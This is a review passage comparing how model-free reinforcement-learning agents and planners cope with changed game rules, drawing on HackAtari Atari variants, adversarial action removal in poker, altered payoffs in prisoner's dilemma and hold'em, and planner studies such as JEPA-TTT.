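Most tests of model-free agents under changed rules use Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 of these games. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games by the time Blüml, Tatai and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The software changes a game by overwriting parts of its memory while it runs.

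Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that make a game easier. If an agent's score falls on an easier game, added difficulty can't be the cause. In *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the changed version all the cars stand still.

In *Pong*, an agent can fail even when a change makes the game easier. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Earlier work had shown that agents learn to rely on this cue to decide where to move. In the changed version, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent, which removes the cue, though a person could still play by watching the ball.

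The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, or more than a month of continuous play. IMPALA coped best of the image-based agents, but even it lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 changed games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image were unaffected by changes of colour, but most gameplay changes still badly hurt their performance.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, but they could learn while playing the changed version for 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. The study therefore shows that the agents' trained behaviour transfers poorly, but it exaggerates how much worse the agents are than people at adapting.

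None of the agents was a planner. A planner given the new version of *Freeway* as its simulator could immediately predict that the cars won't move. A planner with a learned model would probably keep predicting moving cars. The closest evidence comes from Anand and colleagues, who compared MuZero with a similar Q-learning agent on new Procgen levels. MuZero did better, but much of its lead came from learning to predict, and perhaps little from planning.

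### Removing actions

Arahan Kujur's *When Actions Disappear* instead makes the game harder by letting an adversary choose which legal actions to take away from an agent in each situation. The table shows the agent's average result per hand in the largest poker game and per game in a small grid world, where it has to reach a goal without being caught.

| Game | All actions | Random removal | Removal by the adversary |
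|---|---|---|---|
| Poker with 5,531 situations | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |
| Pursuit on a grid | +0.70 | +0.04 | −0.58 |

Always removing the action "up" made no difference on the grid because the agent found another route. The adversary did much more damage because it removed whichever action mattered most in each position.

Kujur approximates the total loss as

$$\Delta V \approx \sum_{h} \rho(h)\,\big[\,Q(h,a^*) - Q(h,a_f)\,\big]$$

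where the sum covers the situations $h$ in which the agent has only one action left. $\rho(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$, $a^*$ is the agent's best action there and $a_f$ is the one it is left with. If a situation comes up in 30% of hands and the forced action is worth 2 chips less than the best one, the removal costs about 0.6 chips per hand.

Even a perfect player would do worse without the good action. To find out how much of the loss a better agent could avoid, one would have to compare the tested agent's play with the best possible play in the game without that action.

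All the agents in these tests were model-free, and they went on training after the removal began. The training method made a large difference. In a smaller poker game, the adversary cost a Q-learning agent 3.55 chips per hand, but only 1.57 for an agent trained with neural fictitious self-play, which averages the agent's past strategies. Researchers who compared a planner with only one model-free agent could easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of planning.

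The victims in this study aren't told that some of their actions have been removed. A planner in the same position would search with actions it no longer has, just as a planner with an outdated simulator tries to go through a locked door. If it knew which actions were missing, it could avoid situations where it would need them.

### When ignoring the rules looks like robustness

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), by Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, covers many more rule changes but uses fixed strategies that neither plan nor learn new rules. Part of the study tests 30 strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. The strategies played under 20 sets of altered payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect, because it didn't change the players' incentives.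 Changes that reversed the incentives had large effects, and one of them made cooperation the best choice in every round.

The other part uses two-player Texas hold'em, with ten simple strategies and five rule changes. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown had the largest effect, moving the average split of the money by about 9 percentage points. Restricting the betting moved it by about 7. Reshuffling hand rankings, reshuffling card values, and removing all cards below ten had smaller effects.

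The poker player that acted at random was the most robust on average. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change can't easily disrupt a strategy that has no pattern. That is probably true, but their robustness score measures how well a strategy does after the changes, so a strategy can also score well because it was already winning. The random player was already winning under the normal rules, where one of the two most elaborate strategies ended up with only 24% of the money against it.

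A strategy can also be unaffected by a new rule because it never used the old one. A player that ignores its cards neither loses nor gains when the ranking of hands changes. A planner uses those rankings to evaluate every hand, so it could lose more than a simple strategy if it isn't told about the change, and gain more if it is.

### Both kinds of agent facing the same change

Few studies of rule changes compare planners with model-free agents. Tamassia and Böhmer, for example, compared planners only with other planners in their altered mazes.

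Pettet and colleagues tested both planners and a model-free agent. In CartPole with much stronger gravity, tree search using the new rules far outscored a model-free agent using its old action values. In Frozen Lake, when the ice became very slippery, tree search far outscored the model-free agent only if the search didn't depend on outdated networks.

In those tests, only the planners received the new rules. Given the updated simulator, the model-free agent could have retrained in about seven minutes. That delay may be acceptable between games, and retraining could then shrink or eliminate the planner's advantage. During a game there is usually no time to retrain, so a planner that receives the new rules has an advantage that a model-free policy can't easily match.

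*JEPA-TTT* (2026) tests agents that are not told the new rules. After the environment's behavior changes, each agent gets 500 episodes of practice. The study compares a planner that keeps updating its learned model with three alternatives: the same planner with its model frozen, the same planner with a different updating method, and a model-free policy that continues training with PPO.

The planner that kept updating its model did best, even though the model-free policy trained on the true rewards while the planners had to estimate rewards with a network fitted in advance. This agrees with the LoCA results on Mountain Car, where MuZero adapted faster than a model-free method.

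The comparison gives both agents the same amount of practice but doesn't match their networks or computation per move. It also doesn't show how much planning contributed to the result. The model-free policy neither learned a model nor searched, so the planner may have won mostly because it learned faster from the same 500 episodes. Testing an agent that trained its policy on simulated experience from the same updated model, and then acted without searching, would separate the effect of faster learning from the effect of search during play.
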